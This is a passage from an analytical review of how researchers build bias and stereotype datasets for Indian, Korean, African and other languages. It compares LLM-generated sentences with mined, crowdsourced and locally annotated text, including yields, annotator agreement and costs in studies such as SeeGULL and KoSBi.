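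On the stricter count, generation does about as well as the classifier on YouTube comments. Its remaining advantage is volume. For the seven other methods, the authors read 1,000 sentences and found about 160 biased ones. At a yield of 36%, the 1,800 generated sentences would contain about 640, and the model could write more within minutes. The YouTube classifier would find only about 120 biased comments unless the authors collected more comments to search.

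A proper comparison would need readers to judge sentences from every source by the same test, in the same language and without knowing where each came from.

### Repetition in the generated sentences

Hada and colleagues found generation the most promising method for producing a high proportion of biased text, but they were disappointed by how little the text varied. The themes were repetitive, and the sentences didn't capture Indian cultural nuances and were too simple to vary much in idiom or language.

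The team generated up to four sentences from each seed, so the 1,800 sentences came from no more than the 500 seeds used for the English dataset. They conclude that choosing diverse seeds is the method's biggest challenge and suggest trying seeds, worked examples and prompts with more Indian context.

From reading the sentences, they judged the generated text to be more repetitive than the mined text. They give no theme count, mean pairwise distance or measure of coverage, so the size of the difference is unknown. They already had LaBSE embeddings, so calculating the average distance between sentences would have taken little extra work. The mined samples could also have been repetitive, particularly the 40 or so biased sentences from the embedding search.

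The complaint about Indian content is easier to support, because *BharatBBQ* gives an idea of what the English material lacks. Of its 71 templates that involve gender, alone or in combination with another characteristic, 25 came from the American test, and Tomar and colleagues wrote the other 46. All but three of the new ones combine gender with religion, region or age. They draw on stereotypes such as north-eastern women being exotic outsiders or Tamil women being overly traditional. A seed about women in general is unlikely to lead a model to any of these. The share of new templates reflects one team's choices about what to add, so it is only a rough guide to the gap.

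### Bias datasets for Indian languages in 2025 and 2026

Later projects have used newer models and produced text with much more Indian content, but none repeated the Hindi comparison with a newer model and a proper count of biased sentences.

*Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the Hindi study in design. It reports a yield of 90% for GPT-generated sentences and describes them as repetitive, simplistic and culturally shallow. But it can't serve as an independent replication, because its text has many of the same figures as the Hindi study, including 7,340 YouTube comments, 343 of them flagged, and yields of 24%, 33%, 36%, 21%, 3% and 0%. Some of these figures conflict with its own results table. It also gives three different yields for the embedding search in different places: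 about 10%, 18% and about 20%.

*IndiCASA* is better evidence of what language models can generate from Indian seed sentences. Santhosh and colleagues started from *IndiBias* (2024), a benchmark that combines a translated American dataset with stereotypes about India, some written with the help of language models. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B write ten stereotypes and ten anti-stereotypes from each seed sentence. Language experts removed duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty sentences, and social scientists checked the rest for cultural accuracy.

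The results include a sentence about a family from the Nai caste working as village barbers, a stereotype that an American seed would be unlikely to produce. The final dataset has 2,575 sentences, 853 of them about gender. Santhosh and colleagues don't report how many sentences the models wrote, so the yield can't be calculated. The seeds also limit the dataset's variety, since the gender sentences cover only 37 contexts, with an average of 23 sentences each.

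Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, drew on people's knowledge at an earlier stage. Annotators from different regions and communities listed stereotypes they had encountered, and five sociologists refined the list and helped choose other situations where bias might appear. This produced more than 1,800 topics, from which GPT-4o wrote short scenarios with a blank for the group's name. In one scenario, based on a stereotype about the Baniya trading caste, people criticise someone at a charity drive for paying more attention to business meetings. Another is about parents who push their children towards the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges.

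Reviewers rejected between about 6% and 28% of the scenarios, depending on the task. The lower end is close to the 8% that Hada and colleagues discarded, so the newer model did not clearly produce fewer unusable texts. The subject matter improved, but people had supplied it. The rejection rates measure whether a scenario suits its task, not whether it is biased, and the benchmark covers caste, religion, region and tribe but not gender.

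Newer models appear to have learned more about South Asian stereotypes than the 2024 sentences revealed. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) used a list of terms linked to local biases to score open-ended texts that models wrote in South Asian languages. To-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi, averaged 0.307 when written for women and 0.043 when written for men. English prompts and American seeds may therefore have hidden some of what the models could produce.

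That knowledge is uneven across the country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) reports that when a question doesn't name a region, models choose practices from central and northern India more often than chance would predict, and most choose those from the west and east less often. This tilt may do little harm for Hindi, whose speakers live mainly in the north and centre. It would reduce coverage in a dataset meant for all of India, even if every sentence seemed authentic to a reader in Delhi.

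Other teams still begin with people or with text that people wrote. *IndRegBias* (2026) collects social media comments about regional bias, written in English and in mixtures of languages. The largest effort on gender is by Karya, an Indian data company whose staff helped write *Akal Badi ya Bias*. Karya plans to work with 30,000 women to record speech about gender bias in six languages, and to use the recordings to build a tool that flags biased sentences in text used for AI.

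## Filtering generated sentences for cultural relevance in India

The six researchers who discarded 8% of the generated sentences were university-educated, fluent in English and working on language technology. For the same paper, Hada and colleagues paid a very different group, 15 women in Kannauj, a district of Uttar Pradesh in northern India, to rate 2,000 new generated sentences in Hindi. They also held a workshop in Lucknow, in the same state, where 14 women came up with biased sentences themselves.

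### Rating translated sentences in Kannauj

The team wanted to find out whether women from low-income rural communities could label the data for a Hindi bias detector. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the 2,000 sentences in English, using the prompts from the earlier English study, with random sentences from COPA, a test of everyday reasoning, as seeds. Human translators then put them into Hindi. The women labeled the sentences using Best-Worst Scaling, picking the most and least biased of four at a time.

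The women's training was a two-hour video call. Two thirds of them lived in households earning less than 12,000 rupees ($144) a month, a third had not passed the tenth grade, and almost all belonged to a marginalised caste.

Agreement between the women who annotated the sentences was 0.08, and it rose only to 0.11 after Hada and colleagues removed answers that took less than 30 seconds. They don't name the statistic, but they interpret 0.08 as random answering. The 0.08 figure isn't comparable with the English study's split-half reliability of 0.86. In 30% of the annotations, the annotator chose the same sentence as both the most and the least biased. Someone who made both choices at random would do this 25% of the time.

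The design would have produced noisy scores even if the women had answered carefully. Each woman judged 261 sets of four sentences, for a total of 3,915 judgments on 4,000 sets. Each sentence was therefore judged about eight times, compared with 16 to 24 times in the English study.

In interviews, most of the women said they hadn't understood the training. Some had trouble with the video call, and others found the formal Hindi difficult or the sentences "nonsensical". The ratings are therefore very weak evidence of what women in Kannauj consider biased.

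Low agreement alone wouldn't prove that the annotators misunderstood the task. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) had three men with at least a master's degree label 285 GPT-2 texts about ethnic groups in New Zealand as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. All three agreed on only 96 texts. Reasonable people can disagree about texts like the one that called a Pākehā (New Zealand European) person "very nice" but added that the family had been in contact with the police. But one sentence can't be both the most and the least biased of four under any view of bias, so the 30% is better evidence of confusion.

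### Why one review rejected 8% and the other 30%

Native Hindi speakers later reviewed all the Kannauj sentences and found that about 30% didn't fit the culture and society of rural India. About 11% of the sentences, such as "the country discovered new land", had no clear meaning in Hindi. Another 17% used words uncommon in India, such as "dating" or "cowboy", and 2% described things unfamiliar to Indians in general, such as Thanksgiving or mowing the lawn.

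Chance can't explain the gap between this 30% and the researchers' 8%, but the two reviews differed in several ways.

| | Researchers' review | Kannauj review |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Six of the paper's authors | Native Hindi speakers |
| Language | English | Hindi |
| Sentences had to suit | India | Rural India |
| Seeds | 70% COPA, mostly hand-picked; 30% *StereoSet* | COPA, picked at random |
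| Rejected | 8% | 30% |

The 30% figure came from the later reviewers, not the rural women. Hada and colleagues don't say how many reviewers there were or where they lived. The reviewers may have resembled the six researchers, who were also native Hindi speakers. The women did complain about nonsensical sentences, but nobody counted how many they would have rejected.

Using rural India as the standard probably made a large difference. A student in Delhi would know what dating is, so a reader checking sentences for India as a whole might accept the word. Without the 17% for unfamiliar words, the Kannauj figure drops to 13%, which is much closer to 8%.

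But translation also contributed to that 17%, because the translators often just spelled the English word in Hindi script, which confused the women. *XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020), a translation of COPA into 11 languages, used a different rule. Translators were to paraphrase a foreign concept if possible, replace it with a similar local one if not, and borrow the foreign word only as a last resort. In Tamil and Haitian Creole, for example, "faucet" became "pipe". The same rule might have saved some of the Kannauj sentences. Translation could also explain part of the 11% with no clear meaning, since the researchers read only English.

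Some of the foreign content was already in the seeds. Ponti and colleagues point out that American English speakers wrote COPA, and that it mentions parking meters, mortgages and lobbyists. "The country discovered new land" is a COPA sentence that Hada and colleagues had already used as a seed in the English study.

But COPA had also supplied 350 of the 500 seeds for the researchers' set. If every sentence they rejected came from a COPA seed, and all seeds produced about the same number of sentences, the rejection rate for COPA seeds would be 8% / 0.7, or about 11%. So dropping *StereoSet* explains little of the gap. Picking the COPA seeds at random may have mattered more, because the team had chosen 300 of the earlier 350 by hand.

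The data can't separate the effects of the readers, the rural standard, the translation and the random choice of seeds. Separating them would require the same people to judge a few hundred of the same sentences in both languages, once for India and once for Kannauj. Until someone does this, 30% is the safer planning figure for a Hindi dataset meant for rural users, because it comes from sentences in that language and setting.

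### What filtering can't add

Deleting the roughly 600 unsuitable sentences would have raised the share that suited rural India from 70% to 100%, but the remaining 1,400 would have covered no new biases. Filtering for relevance can't increase a dataset's coverage of local bias, and it may reduce it.

Caste is the clearest example, since little in the prompts or the American seeds would have led the model to generate sentences about it. Many of the women in Kannauj could probably have described how caste and gender bias combine, but the task only let them choose among the sentences they were shown. Dev and colleagues criticise earlier Indian datasets for similarly letting annotators confirm stereotypes but not contribute them. Their own open survey of students collected more than 2,000 stereotypes, at least 121 of them about caste. Each participant received 1,000 rupees, which works out at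 roughly $4 per stereotype.

Adding stereotypes from the survey also helped a bias test detect more stereotyping. Dev and colleagues gave four language models pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake", and asked whether the second followed from the first. It doesn't, so a model that answers yes is relying on a stereotype. With older lists of regional stereotypes, the models answered yes for 6% to 9% of the pairs. With the survey's stereotypes added, the range rose to 11% to 16%, so the older lists had left out stereotypes that the models had learned.

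Researchers can also write the missing sentences by hand. For *Indian-BhED* (2023), the lead author drew on research literature, hate-speech datasets and personal knowledge to write 106 sentences about caste and 123 about religion, then had three Indian professors check them. The caste sentences cover only Brahmins and Dalits. *IndiBias* includes pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, a "renowned" philosopher is a Brahmin in the first sentence and from the Other Backward Classes in the second, an official category of disadvantaged castes.

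A filter can remove real local bias. In the survey by Dev and colleagues, only two people mentioned the stereotype that members of the Mangala caste are barbers, and both lived in the suburban south. A reviewer from Uttar Pradesh might well have rejected it as meaningless. Similarly, a sentence that shames a woman for dating could express a common prejudice in Mumbai but fail a test of relevance to rural India. Reviewers need to know the society where the detector will operate, so a national dataset needs reviewers from many places.

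Local reviewers may also be reluctant to confirm insults about their own group. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, asked people from 15 countries to rate from 1 to 5 how well known various associations were in their region. Positive associations with a participant's own nationality averaged 4.27 and negative ones 3.51. For other nationalities, the averages were 3.53 and 3.43. A filter that kept only the sentences that members of the targeted group called well known could discard some of the most harmful ones.

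Filtering is still useful when the starting material is good. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) translated an English benchmark of 45,540 sentence pairs about LGBTQ+ people into Dutch, then surveyed the Dutch queer community to check whether the stereotypes were relevant there. The original benchmark's stereotypes came from queer communities. The pairs combine only 177 biased descriptions with different names, identities and sentence frames, so reviewers can check the stereotypes without reading every pair.

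### The Lucknow workshop

Participants in the Lucknow workshop supplied the examples of bias. Hada and colleagues organised the workshop with the Milaan Foundation, an Indian charity that works on women's empowerment. The 14 participants were women aged 18 to 24. Most were studying for a bachelor's degree and had taken part in the charity's earlier activities on gender. The sessions were in Hindi, which has no exact equivalent of the English word "bias". The usual Hindi words mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion.

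The facilitators used stories and role play to bring out beliefs that the women might not have stated if asked directly. In one exercise, the women made up backstories for two frogs. They tended to describe the female frog as "afraid", "weak" and "unsure", and the male frog as "brave" and "curious", although some called him "stupid". They also performed short scenes and listed examples of bias against women. They were tired by the time they tried to write a shared definition of gender bias, and they never settled on one.

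The Lucknow workshop produced more than 80 different sentences, or about six per woman. GPT-3.5 produced far more, but the workshop sentences came from Hindi speakers describing situations they knew, so they needed no translation and were unlikely to include references irrelevant to India, such as cowboys.

Local origin doesn't guarantee broad coverage. About 75% of the pairs who performed scenes at the gender awareness workshop chose to show men and women as equals. Those who showed traditional roles warned that this was how their parents or other people in the community would act. This makes role play a less productive source of biased text. The participants were also young and mostly university students, and Hada and colleagues don't report how many themes the sentences covered or whether any involved caste.

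Eighty sentences are far too few to train a detector, but they could replace the American seeds. With up to four generated sentences per seed, as in the researchers' earlier set, they would produce up to about 320. The researchers didn't try this, so it's unknown whether the model would have kept the local content or returned to familiar themes.

### Larger collections from local people and local text

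Other projects have collected text from far more people. Karya's *Collecting and annotating a corpora of 500,000 text sentences* (2023) describes a project in which 30,000 women in rural India provided more than 500,000 sentences in Hindi and four other languages. Workers then marked the parts that showed gender bias. The grant was $2 million, or about $4 per sentence. Karya doesn't say how many of the sentences were biased, so the cost per biased sentence could be much higher.

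Some of the obstacles in Kannauj also seem avoidable. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) used telephone surveys in local languages to collect stereotypes in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, gathering 3,534 in English and 3,206 in 15 native languages. A similar conversation would spare people from reading formal written text. In IndiaAI's *Sanmati* project on gender bias, women discuss how bias appears in everyday language and help design the labelling scheme before they label anything. IndiaAI's description gives no figures for agreement between labellers, so we can't tell whether this works better than a video call.

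For LACES, Ivetta and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by letting participants build on each other's answers. Each person saw a nationality and an attribute, said how well known the association was, and could add others. Other participants then saw these additions. In about 300 hours, 83 people produced 4,789 associations.

Ivetta and colleagues compared the attributes in LACES with those in five other bias datasets and found that 29.7% had no close match. The figure for SeeGULL, whose candidates came from language models, was 19.6%. But many of the associations in LACES are harmless facts about food, landmarks or sport. Only 338, or 7%, are negative traits, so some of the dataset's novelty comes from material that a bias detector doesn't need.

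Local text is another source and can supply far more examples. In *LIBRA*, Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used 367,384 New Zealand news articles and broadcast transcripts to build a test of bias in language models. They started with keywords for each social group and added words that were similar or often appeared nearby. To avoid irrelevant matches, such as "disabled accounts" in a search about disability, they grouped the articles by topic and searched only the relevant groups. They then swapped the word for the social group in each sentence, for example "man" for "woman", to create a contrasting version. This produced 167,712 test cases without crowdsourcing.

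The local vocabulary is valuable because models often misinterpret it. Pang and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "My karani", which uses a Māori word for grandmother, and it continued as if the karani were a cup of coffee. Of the models they tested, Llama-3-8B did best on such words, but its definitions matched the official ones for only about 7% of them. A model that can't define a word correctly is unlikely to use it well in generated text, and a filter can't add the word afterwards. These are old or small models, so newer ones may do better.

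However, news also has gaps. About 73% of the LIBRA cases concern age, while 0.45% concern religion and 0.02%, or around 34 cases, concern nationality. These shares depend on the keywords and on what New Zealand's media discuss, and may differ greatly from how common each bias is. A sentence that mentions an older person isn't necessarily ageist. Local experts reviewed the cases, but Pang and colleagues report no rejection rate and acknowledge that some cases don't accurately target the intended group.

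Having affected people label local text may help with that problem. In *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023), women and LGBTQIA+ people in South Asia with expertise in online gender abuse labelled tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, so they were judging language that people already used online.

*AfriStereo* (2025) collected 1,163 stereotype pairs through surveys in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, then added 3,917 synthetic pairs and had people validate the results. Survey respondents provided the themes before the model generated more pairs, whereas people in Kannauj saw the sentences only after the model had written them.

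## Generating stereotypes and checking them with local annotators: SeeGULL and KoSBi

Two projects from 2023 used language models mainly to cover groups that earlier bias datasets had left out. Jha and colleagues built SeeGULL by generating stereotypes about nationalities around the world, then asking people in each region which ones they recognised. A team led by the South Korean company NAVER built KoSBi by listing groups that face discrimination in Korea and having a Korean model write sentences about them. KoSBi used local knowledge from the start, while SeeGULL used it mostly at the end.

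### From 100 seeds to 80,977 candidates

SeeGULL contains pairs of a group and an attribute, such as (Italian, gangsters), rather than sentences. This avoids simple, repetitive wording, but anyone who wants to train a detector on them must first turn the pairs into text.

The team started with 100 known pairs about nationalities. Seventy came from a 1951 UNESCO study of the adjectives that people from eight Western countries used for different nationalities. The other 30 came from *StereoSet*, whose American contributors had written, for example, that a Ghanaian man was "skinny and malnourished". The team used separate seeds for US and Indian states, and took the Indian ones from research on stereotypes within India.

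Each prompt listed two seeds, and the model continued the list. After (German, practical) and (British, domineering), the output included (Italians, seductive) and (Japanese, hardworking). In other versions, the team put the attribute first or ended the prompt with half a pair for the model to complete. A hundred seeds form 4,950 combinations of two, and the team ran each combination five times in each order, for a total of 49,500 prompts. They used Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the openly available T0.

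They chose two seeds per prompt after a small trial, in which they ran 100 random combinations five times for each prompt length.

| Seeds per prompt | Unique candidates | Groups | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,459 | 395 | 428 |
| 2 | 3,197 | 303 | 626 |
| 3 | 2,804 | 277 | 487 |
| 4 | 2,573 | 195 | 422 |
| 5 | 2,409 | 235 | 487 |

Prompts with two seed examples produced a third more unique candidates than prompts with five. Jha and colleagues explain that the extra examples constrained the models. A model continues the pattern in its prompt, and five examples define that pattern more narrowly than two, so more of the output repeats. Prompts with one seed produced even more candidates but about a third fewer attributes, and the team chose two seeds to get both quality and diversity. They do not report how many candidates were real stereotypes at each prompt length, so the trial shows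 how prompt length affected variety but not yield.

After removing duplicates and stray text, the team had 80,977 unique candidates, far too many to have people judge them all. They ranked them by a salience score, adapted from a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

salience = tf(attribute, country) × idf(attribute, region)

Here, tf is how often the models attached the attribute to that country, relative to other attributes, and idf is lower for attributes that appear in more places. Usually, idf is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of places to the number with the attribute. If the models gave one attribute to 2 of 40 countries and another to 20, the first would have an idf of ln 20, or 3.0, and the second ln 2, or 0.7. At equal tf, the rarer attribute would score about four times as high.

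The pair (Italian, gangsters) scored 16.1 and (Colombian, poor) scored 3.2. The formula therefore favours variety, because it lowers the scores of generic traits that models attach to everyone. It also lowers the scores of prejudices that really are widespread, such as the belief that people from any poorer country are lazy. The score measures only what the models tend to generate, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone holds the belief.

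The team kept the top 1,000 candidates in each of eight world regions, with each country's share of its region's candidates unchanged. Without this quota, the countries that models write about most could have crowded out the rest. SeeGULL covers 179 national groups, compared with 23 in StereoSet and 24 in CrowS-Pairs, both American datasets, counting only nationality terms.

### Yield under different agreement rules

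Three annotators living in the region judged whether each selected pair was a commonly held opinion about the group, not whether they believed it themselves. All three recognised 1,171 stereotypes, 15% of the 7,750 that at least one annotator recognised.

Jha and colleagues don't give the exact number of candidates annotated, so the overall yields are uncertain. Dividing both numbers by 8,000, the total for eight regions with 1,000 candidates each, would give yields of 97% and 15%, but the regional counts don't fit that total. The team counts 904 stereotypes for East Asia, 899 for sub-Saharan Africa, 787 for the Middle East, 756 for Latin America and 708 for Australia and New Zealand, or 4,054 altogether. To reach the overall count of 7,750, the other three regions would have to supply 3,696 stereotypes from 3,000 candidates. Either some regions had more than 1,000 candidates or the overall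 count includes other judgments. The regional counts are a safer basis for estimating yield. If each of those five regions had 1,000 candidates, the yield under the loosest rule was between 71% and 90%. In sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 90% to 74% when two annotators had to agree.

These yields also cover only the top of a ranked list. Annotators did not judge most of the 80,977 candidates, so the yield of the prompts themselves is unknown.

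The annotation cost $23,100. Jha and colleagues give an average of $0.50 per pair, but at that price $23,100 would cover 46,200 pairs. That figure is closer to the number of individual judgments, which was up to about 45,000 because three people outside the region also judged pairs from seven of the eight regions. If $0.50 was the price of one judgment, three judgments of a pair cost $1.50. The total comes to about $3 for each of the 7,750 stereotypes and $20 for each of the 1,171 unanimous ones. The survey of Indian students by Dev and colleagues cost roughly $4 per stereotype, so generation was clearly cheaper only under the loosest rule for counting stereotypes.

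*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the method in 20 languages with PaLM 2. For three of the languages, annotators in two countries judged the same pairs, which allows a cleaner look at agreement.

| Annotators' country (language) | Pairs | At least one yes | At least two | All three | All three by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish) | 1,229 | 65.8% | 31.0% | 11.6% | 4.7% |
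| Mexico (Spanish) | 1,229 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Portugal (Portuguese) | 1,138 | 79.7% | 45.4% | 21.9% | 11.8% |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 1,138 | 98.0% | 74.5% | 27.7% | 29.7% |
| India (Bengali) | 650 | 67.5% | 35.6% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Bangladesh (Bengali) | 650 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 44.3% | 44.6% |

The same candidates can have a yield of 98% or 22%, depending on the country and on how many annotators must call a candidate a stereotype. Mexico has more stereotypes than Spain if one of the three annotators is enough, but fewer if all three must agree.

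The last column is calculated from the other figures; Bhutani and colleagues do not report it. The average share of yes answers, p, is the sum of a country's three percentages divided by three. For Brazil, p is 66.7%. If all three people said yes at that rate regardless of the pair, they would all say yes to p³ of the pairs, or 29.7%.

In Spain, Portugal and India, unanimous votes were about twice as common as chance predicts, so the annotators shared some knowledge of which pairs were stereotypes. In Mexico, Brazil and Bangladesh, they were about as common as chance predicts. There may still be some real agreement in those three countries, because the chance figure would be a little lower if some annotators said yes more readily than others. But a unanimous vote there is weak evidence that people widely recognise the stereotype. Bhutani and colleagues attribute the differences between countries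 to culture, though part of the cause may be that some annotators said yes more readily.

The published dataset includes every pair that at least one annotator recognized as a stereotype, 25,861 in total, and users can filter it more strictly. This keeps stereotypes that only some people know, but treating the total as the yield applies the loosest possible test.

Annotators may agree more easily on whole texts than on bare pairs, because a post shows how its writer meant the attribute, while (Thai, curry) could be a stereotype or a fact about food. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) collected Reddit posts in four languages and kept only those for which three native speakers independently chose the same stereotype label. That left 17,258 of 26,020 posts (66%). Sun had already removed ambiguous posts before the annotation, which would also raise agreement. The share kept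 still ranged from 47% in Spanish to 87% in German, so the same agreement rule is not equally strict in every language.

### Annotators inside and outside the region

For every region except North America, Jha and colleagues recruited a second group of annotators, who identified with the region but lived in North America. The two groups often knew different stereotypes.

| Pair | Yes votes in the region | Yes votes in North America |
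|---|---|---|
| Italian, gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Indian, smell bad | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sri Lankan, good at cricket | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Colombian, poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japanese, greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With a threshold of two votes, at least 10% of the stereotypes in each region were known only to the group in North America, and at least another 10% were known to both groups. For example, emigrants hear the insult that Indians smell bad, but people who have never left India may not know it. A filter that relied on annotators in India would delete this stereotype, although a detector for American social media needs it.

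In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) define a stereotype by its target group, the attribute, the association between them, the context and the group that holds the belief. Most datasets record only the target and the attribute. On this view, a candidate stereotype has no single correct label until someone specifies whose beliefs matter.

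SeeGULL's in-region annotators were also less local than the name suggests. All those in sub-Saharan Africa lived in Kenya, all those in South Asia in India, and all those in the Middle East in Turkey. An annotator in Kenya might therefore have judged whether a belief about Ghanaians was common. The East Asian group lived in China, Indonesia and Vietnam, so the two people who recognised (Japanese, greedy) didn't live in Japan. They may have reported a prejudice held in neighbouring countries, which is worth recording but isn't what people in Japan believe about themselves.

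The team also had people rate how offensive the most common attributes would be as generalisations about a group. All three raters called the attribute inoffensive for 2,995 stereotypes and gave the top offensiveness score to only 108. Much of SeeGULL therefore consists of stereotypes like "Norwegians are rich", which may matter for a study of stereotypes but would be poor examples of harmful text.

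### What the wider coverage revealed

Jha and colleagues tested whether their pairs exposed more stereotyping in language models than older collections did. They used the same kind of inference test as Dev and colleagues in India, asking, for example, whether "A seductive person bought a coat" implies "An Italian person bought a coat". The figures below are the shares of yes answers. The random pairs match groups with arbitrary attributes.

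| Source of pairs | ELMo | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 36.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| *StereoSet* | 38.3% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.1% | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| SeeGULL | 42.7% | 14.3% | 21.5% |

SeeGULL gave the highest rate for each model. Jha and colleagues describe the worldwide gain as at least twofold, but only ELECTRA's result supports that. The rate with SeeGULL was about 1.7 times as high as with the best older collection for XLNet, and about 1.1 times as high for ELMo. ELMo also output "yes" for 36% of the random pairs, so most of its errors had little to do with stereotypes.

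The regional gains are more convincing. For Latin American groups, ELECTRA's rate rose from about 1% with the older collections to 33% with SeeGULL. For Australians, tests with the older collections found nothing, while those with SeeGULL produced rates of 12% to 77%. For South Asia, however, CrowS-Pairs gave higher rates than SeeGULL in two of the three models. All three models predate 2021, and the team tested only one random attribute per group, so the size of these gains may not carry over to current systems.

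Only about 5% of the distinct stereotypes in *SeeGULL Multilingual* also appear in the English dataset. That figure overstates how much is new, because over half of the stereotypes concern regions within countries, and all of those are new. Among the 9,251 about nationalities, the overlap is 10%. Bhutani and colleagues also counted only exact matches after machine translation, so a synonym such as "hard-working" for "industrious" would have counted as new.

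They then turned the stereotypes into 4,600 multiple-choice questions. For example, a speaker might mention knowing someone "orderly", and the model would choose from four nationalities, only one of which is stereotyped as orderly. The model could also answer that it was unsure.

| Model | Stereotyped answers, local language | Stereotyped answers, English |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 61.3% | 58.9% |
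| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.0% | 15.3% |

Three of the four models gave more stereotyped answers in the local language, so English questions alone would have underestimated the problem. The ranking of the models is less reliable. A model that always picked one of the four groups at random would score 25%, so Mixtral's low score doesn't show that it relied on stereotypes. PaLM 2 generated the candidate pairs, so it might be expected to score high on a test built from its own associations.

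The method also misses groups that are not on its initial list. For *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani and colleagues generated stereotypes only about nationalities and regions within countries. When Verma and colleagues collected stereotypes by telephone in Kenya, their Swahili data shared only four group terms with *SeeGULL Multilingual* and added 168. Across the four countries they studied, the most common subjects were ethnicity and gender, neither of which was on Bhutani and colleagues' list.

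The models may still have learned these stereotypes. In a similar inference test with the Kenyan data in English, Gemini 3 Pro gave stereotyped answers 36% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 29% and GPT-5.1 22%. Verma and colleagues give no rate for random pairs, so some of these answers may be ordinary errors. Still, the results suggest that a prompt naming Kenyan ethnic groups could have produced many stereotypes that a list of nationalities missed.

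### KoSBi: starting from a Korean list of groups

In *KoSBI*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) listed the groups before generating any data. They took categories from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the law behind South Korea's human rights commission, then filled them with groups that matter in Korea, for a total of 72 groups in 15 categories. Six of the categories, containing 28 of the groups, are not shared by the two sources: region of origin within Korea, marital status, pregnancy and birth, family form, criminal record, and education. The list includes people from Jeolla province, remarried people and multicultural families, none of which an American seed would be likely to produce.

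The team judged that they couldn't find enough text online about every group, so they generated it with HyperCLOVA, NAVER's own Korean model. Each item in KoSBi pairs a context sentence that mentions a group with a sentence that could follow it. In one example, the context is that multicultural families are becoming more common in Korea, and the next sentence is that most foreign women married to Koreans come from Southeast Asia. Annotators decided whether the second sentence could harm the group.

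The work went in rounds:

1. The authors and a few annotators prepared about 216 examples in Korean. Each prompt contained ten examples, many of them about the same group or category.
2. HyperCLOVA wrote contexts, which the team asked it to keep neutral. A classifier removed those that weren't about the intended group.
3. For each remaining context, the model wrote three "safe" and three "unsafe" continuations, following separate instructions. A second classifier picked the most ambiguous one for people to label.
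4. The team added the newly labelled examples to the pool, retrained both classifiers and started again.

Choosing ambiguous sentences removes the blunt, repetitive bias that a detector learns quickly, but it also makes classification harder. The continuation classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 69% between the first and second rounds, as difficult examples accumulated.

Three crowd workers judged each item, and the majority decided. Of the final 34,214 pairs, 26.2% had an unsafe context and 48.2% an unsafe continuation. The 48.2% isn't a yield in the usual sense, because the team requested equal numbers of safe and unsafe continuations and then kept the hardest to classify. The 26.2% is more informative, because the team requested neutral contexts and the model still added bias about a quarter of the time.

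Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.46 for contexts and 0.26 for continuations. They note that continuations are harder because their meaning depends on the context. For example, "Yes, that is true" is harmless by itself but unsafe after a claim that some group is always lazy. The preference for ambiguous sentences probably lowered agreement too. In 6,905 cases, at least two annotators saw a specific kind of bias in the continuation, but no majority agreed on which kind.

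With an inter-annotator alpha of 0.26, the majority labels are noisy, but requiring unanimity would have removed many of the subtle examples the team had worked hard to find.

Detectors trained on earlier Korean datasets, which consisted mostly of hateful or offensive comments, had an average F1 over the classes of between 38% and 53% on KoSBi. A detector trained on KoSBi reached 71%. This suggests that the generated sentences contain a kind of bias that the older data lacked. But the test sentences came from the same model and passed through the same filters as the training sentences, which gave the KoSBi detector an advantage. The result doesn't show how well the detector would find subtle bias in text that Koreans write themselves.

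### Local knowledge before or after generation

Adding local knowledge before generation changes what the model writes about. SeeGULL's annotators, like the women in Kannauj, could judge only what they were shown, whereas Lee and colleagues ensured that all 72 of their groups would appear by naming each one in the prompts. Using a Korean model to write in Korean also avoids the translation errors and foreign references that spoiled many sentences in the Indian field study.

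It is hard to say how much this improved relevance. Lee and colleagues discarded sentences that were ungrammatical, incoherent or off-topic, but they don't report how many, so the result can't be compared with the 30% of translated sentences that reviewers found unsuitable for rural India. They also give no theme count or embedding distance for KoSBi. Its 72 groups average 475 pairs each, but without those measures we can't tell whether a group's pairs express five beliefs about it or 50.

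KoSBi still needed annotators from the groups it covers. Of its 200 crowd workers, 199 were from South Korea, but only one identified as LGBTQ+, one reported a disability and two were 65 or older. All three groups are targets in the dataset. The workers could judge whether a sentence sounded plausible in Korea, but few could say from experience whether a sentence about these groups would hurt the people it described.

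*AfriStereo* combines the two approaches by giving the model its African survey answers as examples. The survey answers were often general, such as "women are weak", while the generated pairs were more specific, such as a claim that drivers of *matatus*, Kenya's shared minibuses, drive like maniacs. Ethnicity and profession made up 32% of the survey stereotypes but 69% of the generated ones.

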